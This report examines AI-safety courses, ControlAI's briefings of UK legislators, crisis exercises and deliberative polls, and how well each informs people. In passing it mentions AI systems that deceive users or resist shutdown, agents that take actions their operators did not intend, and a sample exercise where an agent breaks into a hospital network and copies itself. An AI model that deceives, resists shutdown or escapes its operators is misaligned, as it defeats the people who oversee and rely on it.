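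The courses also differ in where they start. The Center for AI Safety begins with how AI systems work, while BlueDot begins with what is at stake and the race between developers. There is a good argument for BlueDot's order, since busy adults may give up on neural networks if they don't yet see why they should care. But whether companies and countries are in a race to AGI is disputed, and a student who meets the claim on the first day has little means of testing it. An official who has to advise both believers and sceptics would do better to start with a short technical introduction. None of the three providers seems to have tried both orders and compared the results.

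Course designers also have to choose how much disagreement to include. BlueDot advertises the AGI course to people who "don't think the people building AGI have a serious plan". A group that shares this view is unlikely to argue much. Jones found in 2024 that participants agreed too often in an exercise where they voted on controversial statements, and tried different statements to get livelier discussions. By September 2026 the AGI course included a section on objections, but it came in the fourth of five units, after three units on the race, the pace of progress and the ways AI could cause harm.

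BlueDot Impact's *Context Week* was a four-day residential event for 24 people that ended on September 3, 2026. Participants read primary sources and then debated from positions the organisers had assigned. People who have to defend a view they reject are more likely to look for the best arguments for it.

### Education or recruitment

Critics complain that courses like these recruit people into a movement, and BlueDot Impact is open about wanting recruits. In a profile for job-seekers, it wrote, "Our goal isn't just to educate people", and said it wants them to work on the most important problems. In *Startup studio*, it estimated that about 2,000 people worked full-time on AI safety and called for 100,000 by 2030. In MATS's *Dewi Erwan (BlueDot Impact)*, a page for people seeking a research mentor, chief executive Dewi Erwan suggested persuading groups such as elite military units and mathematics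 olympiad winners "to go all-in on AI safety".

The movement also has close links with its funders. BlueDot lists Coefficient Giving among the places where its graduates work. The courses may mostly reach people who are already interested. According to *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective*, 90% of participants in a summer programme on machine learning safety had some earlier contact with AI safety or with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good.

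BlueDot answers that it tells people what they are signing up for. In 2024 about 1% of responses to its end-of-course survey complained that the course emphasized careers too much, and one participant found the careers lesson "out of touch" with a course that had otherwise been very educational. Jones replied that learning about careers in AI safety is part of learning about the subject, and that the course description had made the aim clear. The founders also promised in *Announcing BlueDot Impact* that participants would engage "deeply and critically" with the literature. Some students like the practical emphasis. In *Completing the BlueDot AGI Strategy Course*, a participant who works on science and innovation in Nigeria praised the AGI course for it.

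AIGS Canada has faced a harsher version of the criticism. In a rebuttal, it accused The Logic, a Canadian business publication, of portraying the AI safety movement as financially motivated and ignoring the growing number of scientists who are worried about AI.

A course can recruit people into a field and still teach accurate material, as medical schools do when they teach anatomy. But doctors mostly agree about anatomy, while AI specialists disagree widely about the risk of catastrophe. A student might study the evidence carefully, decide that the danger is small and go back to their old job. That could be a success for education, but a statistic about graduates who find impactful roles would not count it. BlueDot's review of its June 2024 course listed participants "failing to grasp the impact of catastrophic risks" as a common failure. Some of them may have misunderstood the material,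 and others may have understood it and disagreed.

A ministry should therefore be cautious about relying on such a course as its only training for officials. It could use many of the same readings, but it would want to measure success differently.

### An illustration: ten hours for a civil servant

The course below is an invented example, as are its figures unless a source is named. The student is an official with no technical training who will have to advise a minister on AI.

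A real course for a similar audience already exists in Canada. Public Policy Forum's *AI Policy Compass* describes three half-days of teaching for policy professionals, at a price of $1,500 plus tax. One objective listed in Public Policy Forum's *Navigating the Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* is that participants will "demonstrate confidence to act as AI policy leaders". People can become more confident without learning anything, so the outcomes here are tasks that an official could get wrong:

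- Explain what a passed safety test does and does not rule out.
- Classify a reported incident as misuse, an accident or loss of control, and name the evidence that would change the answer.
- Turn a vague forecast into one that events could prove wrong.
- Write a one-page note for a minister that separates evidence from guesswork and includes the best argument against its own advice.

| Hours | Subject | What the official does |
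|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | How developers train and test AI systems | Explains why a test result may not hold for the next version |
| 3–4 | Kinds of risk | Classifies ten real incidents |
| 5–6 | Forecasts | Does the exercise below |
| 7–8 | How serious is the danger? | Argues an assigned side, then switches |
| 9–10 | This month's laws and incidents | Writes the note for the minister |

Only the last two hours need new material each time the course runs.

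In the forecasting exercise, the official starts with a real prediction. AIGS Canada's *Preparing for the AI Crisis* (2025) warned that the leading companies were trying to build AI that is smarter than people, and that they "could succeed in as little as 1-3 years". This prediction is vague because "smarter" is undefined, "could" is compatible with a probability of 5% or 80%, and "as little as" gives only the early end of a range. If no such system existed by October 2028, the prediction would not have been proved wrong.

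The official then rewrites the prediction so that it could be proven wrong. For example, it might become "By October 31, 2028, an AI system will complete at least 90% of a fixed set of week-long tasks from this ministry without human help." Everyone in the class writes down a probability for the prediction before hearing anyone else's.

Next, they use the forecast to make a decision. Suppose that preparing for such a system costs $10 million and would prevent $100 million of damage if the system arrives by the deadline, but would achieve nothing otherwise. If *p* is the probability that it arrives by the deadline, the expected saving is *p* × $100 million, so preparing is worthwhile when *p* is above 10%. Three forecasters give 5%, 30% and 70%. The ministry doesn't need to settle the disagreement between the last two, because both estimates are above 10%, but it does need to find out why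 the other forecaster said 5%. If preparing cost $50 million, the threshold would be 50%, and the disagreement between 30% and 70% would affect the decision.

Finally, the official has to explain why a survey in which 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 does not mean the probability is 91%. The figure is the share of staff who expected this, and it would be the same if each of them had thought the outcome 60% likely.

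Sixty officials volunteer, and the ministry draws lots to decide which 30 take the course in spring and which 30 wait until autumn. All 60 take one version of a 20-question test before the spring course and the other version just after it. Half of each group starts with version A and half with version B, in case one is easier.

Half of the wrong answers exaggerate the danger and half play it down. For example, one wrong answer is that an agent which deletes the wrong files must be trying to escape human control, and another is that a model which passed a hacking test in May must be safe after an update in June. If the course only made people more worried, they would do better on some questions and worse on others.

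The officials also state how sure they are of each answer, from 50% to 100%. The examiner counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, subtracts the stated confidence, and squares the difference. Lower scores are better. Someone who is always 90% sure but right only half the time averages 0.41, while someone who always says 50% averages 0.25. A course that raised confidence without adding knowledge would make this score worse.

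Before anyone takes the first test, the ministry writes down what would count as failure. The course has failed if the spring group's average gain doesn't exceed the waiting group's by at least three questions, if the spring group's confidence scores get worse, or if it has lost more than half of its advantage when both groups take a third test three months later. If individual gains have a standard deviation of about 3.5 questions, the standard error of the difference between the groups is about 0.9, so chance alone would rarely produce a gap of three. Officials who quit the course halfway still have to take the tests, because leaving them out could make the course look more effective than it is.

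## Briefings and training for legislators and officials

BlueDot's introductory course takes 25 hours. A civil servant might find that time over a few weeks, but a member of parliament almost never could. British MPs typically have three to five staff, many of whom work mainly on constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords have none. García Martínez (2025) described these limits in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, after meeting more than 70 UK politicians for ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

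García Martínez judged that 80–85% of these politicians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasional chatbot use. One staff member told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones". One politician was sure that a company's board would stop it from building anything too dangerous. She did not test anyone's knowledge, and as a campaigner, she may notice ignorance more readily than knowledge. However, there are few other first-hand reports of what legislators know about AI.

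### How ControlAI recruits supporters

ControlAI began briefing UK politicians in September 2024, when it had no contacts in Parliament. Its method has five steps: cold contact, a briefing, a signature, a public statement and action in Parliament.

At first García Martínez looked for politicians with a known interest in AI. This was slow, so she also wrote to people who had shown none. She followed up persistently when they did not reply, and at the end of each meeting she tried to get the name of a colleague who might be interested.

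A briefing takes about 45 minutes, usually with two ControlAI staff. García Martínez likes to start with a one-sentence statement from 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. She hands over the list of signatories, which includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. She explains that if she asserted the risk herself, the politician would expect her to prove it, and a campaigner lacks the standing to do that.

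She then explains how training differs from ordinary programming ("AI is grown, not built") and says that companies are developing agents as well as tools. She compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, which must meet safety standards before anyone uses them. She also brings press articles and cites a YouGov poll, commissioned with ControlAI, in which 87% of respondents wanted developers to prove that their systems are safe before release.

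Some of the briefing work is teaching. García Martínez corrects the misconception that an AI system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against its developers. The school lesson on phrases such as "AI thinks" could encourage this misconception. Many politicians were surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives a user or resists shutdown, no engineer programmed it to.

The request to sign the campaign statement comes at the end. The statement first repeats the experts' warning about extinction. It then praises specialised AI for science and medicine but says superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It closes by urging the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems.

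Legislators did sign a text containing the word "extinction", though staff and MPs who saw a draft had predicted that nobody would. The first signatures took a long time to get. García Martínez recalls in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that support grew steadily to about 40 or 50 legislators, then faster as supporters introduced their colleagues. By May 5, 2026, there were 125 supporters, 93 in Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, according to an assessment that lgonza and a co-author posted on the Effective Altruism Forum.

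Some supporters then acted in Parliament. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026. In March the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's input, that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. In September Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that ControlAI drafted the bill and that such bills very rarely become law. Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it, but the government said it was not the right approach.

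In November, Ben Lake, whom ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* lists as a supporter, led the first debate on regulating advanced AI in the Commons chamber (Davies, 2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*). ControlAI has therefore helped to put the issue on Parliament's agenda within about two years, though it has not changed the law.

### Half of whom?

Between September 2024 and February 2026, García Martínez gave 140 first briefings. Politicians attended 126 of them, online or in person, and the other 14 were for staff only. MPs made up 42% of the sample, peers 35% and members of the devolved legislatures 22%.

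In May 2025 she reported that one in three of the politicians she had met had signed. The rate later rose to about one in two, according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026). The assessment by lgonza and a co-author gives a figure of 48.5%. It was written outside ControlAI but is not independent, as its authors acknowledge. They relied on ControlAI's data and belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped to found.

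The 48.5% is a share of the politicians who met ControlAI and had not already signed, so it leaves out anyone who signed by email without a meeting or in person before the meeting began. This is a sensible way to count, because dividing all 125 signatures by the roughly 160 meetings would give an inflated 78%. But the authors do not give the two numbers they used to calculate the percentage.

If all 160 meetings were first meetings, each with one politician who had not yet signed, a signing rate of 48.5% would account for about 78 signatures, leaving about 47 that came without a briefing. ControlAI attributes only five to ten supporters to emails from constituents, so most of the others probably signed after ControlAI or a colleague approached them.

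The rise from a third to a half is also hard to interpret. If ControlAI counted in the same way both times, more than 60% of the politicians it briefed after May 2025 must have signed. Its staff may have become more persuasive with practice. Later politicians could also see dozens of colleagues' names on the list, and those who met ControlAI through an introduction may already have been partly convinced.

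Lawmakers who agree to a 45-minute briefing on the threat from AI are unlikely to be typical of their colleagues. ControlAI says it began with cold outreach to all UK lawmakers, and lgonza calculates that the 125 supporters are about 9% of that group. Both percentages are correct, but the higher one covers only lawmakers who agreed to be briefed.

ControlAI also had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many of the politicians it briefed would have signed after reading a single email. The assessment compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and estimates that it recruited about 94 politicians a year, against 87 for a 2011 campaign for a referendum on EU membership and 45 for a recent climate campaign. This gives some indication of ControlAI's efficiency as a campaign but doesn't measure how briefings affect the people who receive them. The assessment also counts from December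 2024. Counting from September, when García Martínez says the briefings began, lowers the rate to about 75 a year.

lgonza and the co-author concede that some politicians might have reached the same views anyway. They still think ControlAI was clearly the main cause, because so many legislators have spoken publicly about extinction risk only in the UK. That is fairly convincing as an explanation of the signatures, since ControlAI wrote the statement and asked people to sign it. It is weaker as an explanation of what the politicians believe. Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit in 2023 and has a government institute that tests advanced models, so its politicians had other reasons to take an interest.

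On September 7, 2026, Narayan, the minister for AI, told the Commons about several incidents over the summer in which AI agents took consequential actions that their operators had not intended (*Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). Sobel introduced the bill the next day. The first 125 signatures came before the incidents, but the incidents may well have won over some of the politicians who wrote to Burnham that week.

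### What a signature can mean

García Martínez calls a public stance "a tangible, verifiable signal" that politicians understand the issue and care about it. A public stance is good evidence that politicians are willing to be associated with the campaign, but much weaker evidence that they understand the issue.

The statement combines several claims, and a politician might sign because of only one of them. Nobody can dispute that prominent experts have warned of extinction. Labour had promised binding regulation before it won the 2024 election, so a Labour MP could sign just to hold the government to its word. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who leads the campaign in Parliament, told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that success would mean both official recognition of superintelligence as a security threat and serious investment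 in Britain's own AI capabilities. A list of supporters doesn't show whether each one cares mostly about investment or about extinction.

Politicians can also understand a briefing and still refuse to sign, which counts as a failure in ControlAI's figures. They might accept that loss of control is possible but think that binding rules would come too early, or that British rules would achieve little while the leading companies are American and Chinese.

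Speeches reveal more than signatures about what politicians have absorbed. In the Lords debate of January 8, 2026, transcribed by Parallel Parliament (2026), one peer said that Anthropic's chief executive put the chance of AI "destroying humanity" at between 10% and 25%. Dario Amodei did give that range in 2023, but it was for anything going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation, which included misuse and conflict between states as well as failures of the AI itself. It is impossible to tell whether the peer's mistake came from a briefing, a newspaper or memory.

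### Why ControlAI wants public commitments

ControlAI has several reasons for asking politicians to go public. One is that politicians are too polite to tell a visitor that a meeting was a waste of time, as García Martínez points out. She therefore looks for actions that require some commitment, such as a signature, an introduction to a colleague or an offer to sponsor an event, which are a better measure of a meeting's value than a feedback form.

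A second reason is what ControlAI calls common knowledge. A hundred MPs may each worry privately about superintelligence but say nothing because each thinks the other 99 would laugh. If they all sign a public list, they learn that others share their worry, and joining becomes less risky for the next person. The faster growth after the first 40 or 50 supporters fits this account, although rising public interest in AI would have produced the same pattern.

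Signing also gives a politician something to do. One politician interrupted García Martínez to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" An MP who goes home frightened but without a next step will soon turn back to other issues, such as bus services.

Finally, ControlAI argues that politicians already hear plenty from industry. lgonza and a co-author reviewed government records from late 2024 to the end of 2025 and found that industry voices outnumbered others by 8.7 to 1 in meetings about AI at the UK's technology ministry. The comparison is indirect, because those meetings were with ministers and ControlAI mostly briefs backbenchers. But a legislator who meets only companies also gets a one-sided education.

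The main drawback is that people who have taken a public position find it harder to change their minds, which matters here because the evidence changes every few months. ControlAI's statement calls for binding regulation, but its staff now argue for a ban on superintelligence, which people who signed the statement have not necessarily agreed to. A supporter who later came to think a ban was a mistake would have to say so in front of colleagues, some of whom joined on that supporter's recommendation.

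### Training that asks for no signature

Universities sell courses for policymakers that end in a certificate. The University of Oxford's *Artificial Intelligence for Policy Makers (online)* costs £1,440 and consists of six four-hour sessions over two weeks. Most of the syllabus covers how governments can use AI and should regulate it. One of the nine taught modules is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is labelled speculative in the course description. For the final project, groups spend about ten hours designing policies for AGI. To earn the certificate, participants must attend at least 75% of the sessions and hand in the project, but they do not have to pass a test.

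Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Governance, Safety, and Risk Assessment for Policy Makers* mainly covers laws, standards and methods of risk assessment. Participants compare AI laws with privacy laws and follow the development of an AI policy from start to finish. This would be useful to an official who has to write such a policy, but less useful to one deciding whether to believe a company's safety claims. One of the technical tools on the syllabus, OpenAI's Safety Gym, dates from 2019, before chatbots like ChatGPT were available.

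The best-known American programme for legislators' staff is a boot camp that Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI has run since 2022. Congressional aides from both parties spend a few days on campus learning about AI from academics and other specialists. Training aides makes sense because they draft the questions and the bills. But aides have to apply, so the boot camp has the same self-selection problem as ControlAI's briefings, and Stanford does not appear to have published any test of what participants learn.

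In the UK, the charity Sense about Science organises Evidence Week, when researchers set up stalls in Parliament and talk to anyone who comes. *What Evidence Week Taught Us About Engaging with Parliament* (Wymes, 2026) describes how a team from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative spent months preparing a script of under five minutes and then hardly used it. Some visitors already knew a lot about AI infrastructure, while others were new to the basic ideas, and they wanted to discuss different subjects, such as national security, jobs or Britain's position in the world. Wymes thought the most valuable result was the relationships that began there. That may be true, but it is no easier to verify than a claim that visitors learned something.

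The most careful attempt to design an AI lesson for politicians is a Norwegian workshop described in *The Design and Evaluation of a Hands-on AI Literacy Workshop for Politicians* (Hopsø and Svanæs, 2025). Hopsø and Svanæs reported finding no literature on educational interventions for lawmakers, though they did not carry out a systematic review and may have missed some. The lack of results is still striking, because legislators have been making decisions about AI for years.

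One three-hour workshop is built around five exercises, with 22 learning outcomes drawn from interviews with five young people and five AI experts. In one exercise, pins on a board represent houses, placed by size and price. Participants stretch a string through the pins to fit them as closely as possible, then use it to predict the price of a house that is not on the board. The pins represent the training data, and the string represents the model. In another exercise, participants rate job applicants based on a company's existing staff and see how the ratings reproduce the company's past preferences.

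Hopsø and Svanæs tried the workshop on three politicians, all boys aged 15 to 17, and interviewed them afterwards. They reported "meaningful learning gains", but gave no test before or after. One participant said that people on his side of politics often dismiss bias in AI, and that he now understood how it could arise. This is one person's account on the day, so it can't show whether his view changed for good. The pilot showed that the exercises work in practice, but a trial with three people could not show more than that. The next step is to try them on members of the Norwegian parliament, who are much harder to recruit.

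### Crisis exercises

Officials can also learn by acting out a crisis. In a typical exercise, teams play roles such as the prime minister, the head of an AI company and a foreign government. The organiser announces an incident, such as an AI agent breaking into a hospital network and copying itself elsewhere. Each team has a few minutes to decide what to do, then the organiser describes the consequences and starts the next round.

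In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ran a four-hour exercise simulating a security incident involving an AI system, with more than 50 specialists from government and industry. After a second exercise, it published a guide to how companies and agencies should share information about such incidents. In Intelligence Rising, a longer game created by academic researchers, teams playing governments and companies compete to develop advanced AI over several imagined years. By 2024 its organisers had run 43 games, and they published the patterns they noticed in how people played.

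An exercise can teach players things that a lecture cannot, such as that nobody in the room has the legal power to order a data centre to shut down, or that the only person who understands the system works for the company that caused the problem. If a British minister had taken part in one in early 2026, they might have asked for something like Sobel's amendment without meeting a campaigner.

But the organiser writes the scenario and decides what follows from each choice. If every round ends in disaster unless the players regulate, they will learn to regulate. Psychologists have found that vividly imagining an event can make it seem more likely, so a day spent fighting a simulated rogue AI may raise players' estimates of the danger without giving them any evidence for it. A fair organiser would include some false alarms and rounds in which drastic action does more harm than the incident.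 As with the university courses, there seems to be no published study comparing players' skills afterwards with those of similar officials who did not play.

### Teaching or advocacy

The difference between ControlAI's advocacy and other groups' educational work is one of degree. The Oxford team at Evidence Week did not ask for signatures, but its five-minute script included recommendations on how Britain could secure access to the best AI models. Oxford's course for policymakers devotes eight of its nine taught modules to present-day AI and its final project to artificial general intelligence, a choice that also conveys an opinion about what matters.

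García Martínez follows some of the rules of good teaching. She tells other campaigners to admit when a question is outside their expertise, to say how certain they are, and never to adjust the message to please a particular party. But she also says that superintelligence "cannot be developed safely or controllably", as if this were settled. Many specialists would agree that nobody knows how to do it today, but whether it will remain impossible is one of their main disagreements.

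Official advice can sound quite different. On November 30, 2026, Burnham read MPs part of a letter from the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The institute wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. It added, "How far this goes is highly uncertain". Politicians who hear both the warning and the uncertainty are better placed to decide what to do, but they may be less likely to sign anything.

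One practical way to tell teaching from campaigning is to see how the speaker handles an objection. García Martínez has a prepared answer to the suspicion that AI companies exaggerate the danger to attract investment: scientists with no such interest give the same warning, and some employees have risked losing millions of dollars to speak out. This is a good answer, but a teacher would also describe the specialists who have no financial interest and are not worried. ControlAI is open about being a campaign, so it has no duty to do this. A parliament that wants its members to hear both sides could invite ControlAI and one of its critics to the same meeting.

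### Measuring what legislators learn

The waiting-list trial described earlier for civil servants would need changes for politicians, who are few, busy and unlikely to take a 20-question test. But an organization that sends politicians cold emails can easily create a comparison group by choosing at random whom to email first.

Suppose a campaign randomly selects 200 of 400 politicians it has never contacted and invites them to a briefing. Forty attend, and 20 of those sign. Another four sign without attending, for a total of 24 signatures from the invited group. In the same period, ten of the 200 uninvited politicians also sign, perhaps after reading the news. The invitations therefore produced about 14 extra signatures. If an invitation has no effect on people who decline it, the briefings persuaded 14 of the 40 attendees, or 35%. The campaign would have reported 50% if it had counted every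 attendee who signed.

The calculation would underestimate the briefings' effect if new supporters persuaded colleagues on the waiting list to sign, as ControlAI hopes they will. Randomly assigning whole groups, such as parties' regional delegations, would reduce this problem, but a parliament has too few separate groups for a precise estimate.

Signatures would still measure only persuasion. To measure knowledge, researchers could use the official record of debates, which covers every member and takes up nobody's time. Markers who did not know which politicians had been briefed would read speeches and written questions about AI from the six months before and the six months after the lots were drawn. They would check whether the facts were right, whether the speaker distinguished misuse from loss of control, and whether the speaker correctly explained what any quoted estimate meant, which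 the peer who misreported Amodei's 10–25% did not do.

Many politicians never speak about AI, and those who do may be reading words that a campaigner helped to write, since ControlAI says it advises on debates and amendments. The researchers should therefore also ask each politician for a confidential ten-minute interview, including those who turned down the briefing. They could show each one a short report of a safety test and ask what it does and does not rule out, then ask for the best argument against the politician's own position on regulation. A politician who had learned a lot from ControlAI and decided not to sign would do well in this interview.

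Crisis exercises need a different test. A month or two after an exercise, the organiser could give the players a new scenario without warning and time how long they take to find out who has the authority to act and what evidence they need first. A second group of officials, chosen at random, would read a ten-page briefing instead of playing the game, then face the same scenario. If they did just as well, the government could save the cost of the exercise.

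## What happens to people's views when they are informed

Hardly anyone has randomly chosen which politicians to brief about AI, but researchers often run similar survey experiments with the general public. They show randomly chosen groups different messages and then ask everyone the same questions.

### Do warnings of catastrophe distract people?

Some critics say the debate about extinction draws attention away from harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and faked pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

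Three groups of participants each read five news headlines with their opening lines. One group read about existential risk, another about immediate harms, and the third about good news on AI. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the tone would be the same across groups. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome. The later experiments also asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

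The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. A rise of 0.25 is equivalent to one person in four moving up one point while everyone else stays the same. Belief in AI's capacity for immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the rise in the third could easily be due to chance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran. Even after reading about catastrophes, people still thought immediate harms were more likely.

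In the second experiment, however, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed statistical significance after correction. The third and largest experiment found no such drop. Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses, and at the usual 5% threshold three or four would look significant even if all 69 were false, so a single result that failed to repeat deserves little weight.

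The experiments are good evidence that individuals can worry about both kinds of risk. But participants rated each risk separately, so they didn't have to choose between them, as institutions do. A parliamentary committee that uses its only AI hearing of the year to discuss extinction cannot use it to discuss hiring software, even if its members are concerned about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, similarly points out that the experiments leave open what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

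### Longer texts and a public lecture

Headlines report that somebody is worried but give hardly any reasons. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) instead gave Americans packets of articles. Between January and May 2026, they randomly assigned participants to one of five packets and surveyed them before and after reading. To make sure that people had read the articles, they excluded anyone who scored below seven out of nine on a comprehension test, which left 815 responses.

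Four of the packets were neutral explanations of language models or recommendation systems, each seven or eight pages long. Two described how models "think" and "make decisions", and two conveyed the same content without such human terms. The wording made little or no difference to people's views on who is responsible for harm, whether humans could lose control of AI, or how well safety testing works. Correcting phrases such as "AI thinks", as the school framework recommends, may therefore do little to help or mislead people, at least adults after one reading. Years of repetition in a classroom could have a larger effect.

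The fifth packet contained real articles warning of catastrophe, and it substantially shifted the views of the 97 people who read it. One passage compared AI's future power with that of nuclear weapons and called for immediate action. The packet was meant to check whether a single reading session could change opinions at all, so it did not need to include the other side. Its readers became more alarmed after reading only the case for alarm, which is weak evidence of what they would have thought after also reading a good reply.

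A public lecture can at least include some objections. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk on March 11, 2026. Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments collected beforehand, and the audience had 13 minutes for questions.

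Of about 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from about 50% to about 70%, while the average rose by about six points. The median exaggerates the change because people chose from seven broad bands, and 61% picked the same one both times. The audience was unusually worried to begin with, since the median AI researcher in a 2023 survey answered a similar question with 5%.

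Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Nine of the 15 people who had known a little about the subject raised theirs, and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. The newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers, 0.8 points on a five-point scale, after about an hour with one speaker. Nobody tested their knowledge, so it is unclear how much they learned. There was also no control group, and the speaker was one of the two people who reported the results.

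Campaigners use this kind of evidence to look for messages that persuade people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who tested messages on 1,063 people, argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that talk of extinction has failed to mobilise the public for long, and that concern rises when people hear about harms closer to home, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. Their conclusion fits what Hoes and Gilardi found about the public's priorities, though ControlAI has recruited politicians with a statement that mentions extinction in its opening lines. The message that best moves people to act could still be a poor guide to the size of each risk.

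### How a deliberative poll works

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, devised the deliberative poll in 1988 to find out what the public would think about an issue if it had time to study it. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, describe the usual procedure:

1. A polling firm recruits a random, representative sample of citizens and asks their opinions on a set of proposals.
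2. Participants receive briefing material that outsiders have checked for accuracy and balance.
3. They discuss the proposals in small groups.
4. They put questions to experts who disagree with one another.
5. They answer the original survey again.

In a well-designed poll, a control group also answers both surveys without joining the discussions, so that the organisers can subtract any change that would have happened anyway.

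Most voters have little reason to study a policy in detail, because one vote among millions almost never decides anything. Fishkin calls this "rational ignorance". He told democracy.community that the poll overcomes it by giving each person one voice in a group of about ten.

Hewitt and colleagues argue that the resulting changes of opinion are unusually legitimate, because people who disagree about which way public opinion should move can still agree that the procedure is fair. Participants also hear facts they would otherwise have missed, and any who change their minds do so for reasons they accept themselves.

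### Stanford's polls on AI

The most fully documented deliberative poll on AI took place on October 28–29, 2023, in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla et al., 2024) reports that 1,545 people met by video to discuss 38 proposals about AI chatbots, including whether chatbots should use emotional cues and whether users should be allowed to have romantic relationships with them. Software divided the speaking time and prompted quiet participants. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran the event with Meta, which makes chatbots, and the Behavioural Insights Team, a research company.

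| Country | "AI has a positive impact": before | After | Had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% | 62.0% | 74.3% |
| Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% | 61.7% | 69.0% |
| Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% | 64.2% | 73.6% |
| United States | 49.8% | 54.4% | 59.5% | 71.3% |

Participants became more positive about AI in all four countries, while still recognizing its faults. The share agreeing that chatbots reproduce the biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points in Spain and the United States. But fewer people in every country believed that chatbots would make students lose their ability to think critically.

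The last two columns suggest another reason participants may have become more positive. Many seem to have tried a chatbot for the first time between the two surveys, and may have liked it. That experience could have changed their minds as much as the discussion did.

The sample was also less random than the textbook procedure requires. YouGov interviewed 16,344 people from its opt-in panels, and about a third were interested in taking part. Of those it invited, 39% attended and completed the final survey. Chang and colleagues weighted the results by characteristics such as age, sex and education, and describe them as generalisable to each country's population. That claim is too strong, because weighting by these characteristics cannot correct for participants' interest in a weekend discussion about chatbots.

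The control group only partly solves this problem. Its members had also expressed interest, but 74% of them completed the second survey, which took far less time than the discussions. The people who spent a weekend on the discussions were probably more interested in the subject. If the American control group had become three points more positive, deliberation would account for less than two of the 4.6 points in the table, and even that difference might reflect who turned up.

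Stanford has since held other polls on AI. In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about jobs, health care and housing, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. Another poll, with Meta, was on wearable AI devices. The poll closest to the risks of advanced AI was on AI agents. The lab's *People Shaping AI* describes how 503 people from the United States and India discussed them in November 2025. Participants were happy to use agents for low-risk tasks but wary of using them for medical and financial ones. They became more open to these uses if the agent had to ask for approval before acting.

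Six companies took part in that forum, including Microsoft, Meta and Cohere, a Canadian AI developer. Cohere's chief AI officer said the results showed how important the company's existing priorities were, and a Meta vice-president said technology served people better when it was grounded in their feedback. Neither named a product decision that the forum had changed. None of these polls was about loss of control. A rule that agents must ask for approval helps only while the agent obeys it, and the same is true of the human override in the school lesson on self-driving cars.

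A chatbot can brief people far more cheaply than a weekend event. Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six AI models about proposals from four earlier deliberative polls or, in the control group, about travel. After about ten minutes, opinions on the proposals tended to move in the same direction as in the polls. But the polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by about 0.3 points on a ten-point scale, while the chats left it unchanged. The narrowing seems to come from talking to someone from the other party, not from information alone.

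### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly also brings together ordinary people chosen partly by lot, but they write recommendations instead of answering the same survey twice. In November 2025 the EPFL AI Center, a research centre at a Swiss technical university, held one for French-speaking Switzerland. The centre's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives an unusually candid account of who took part.

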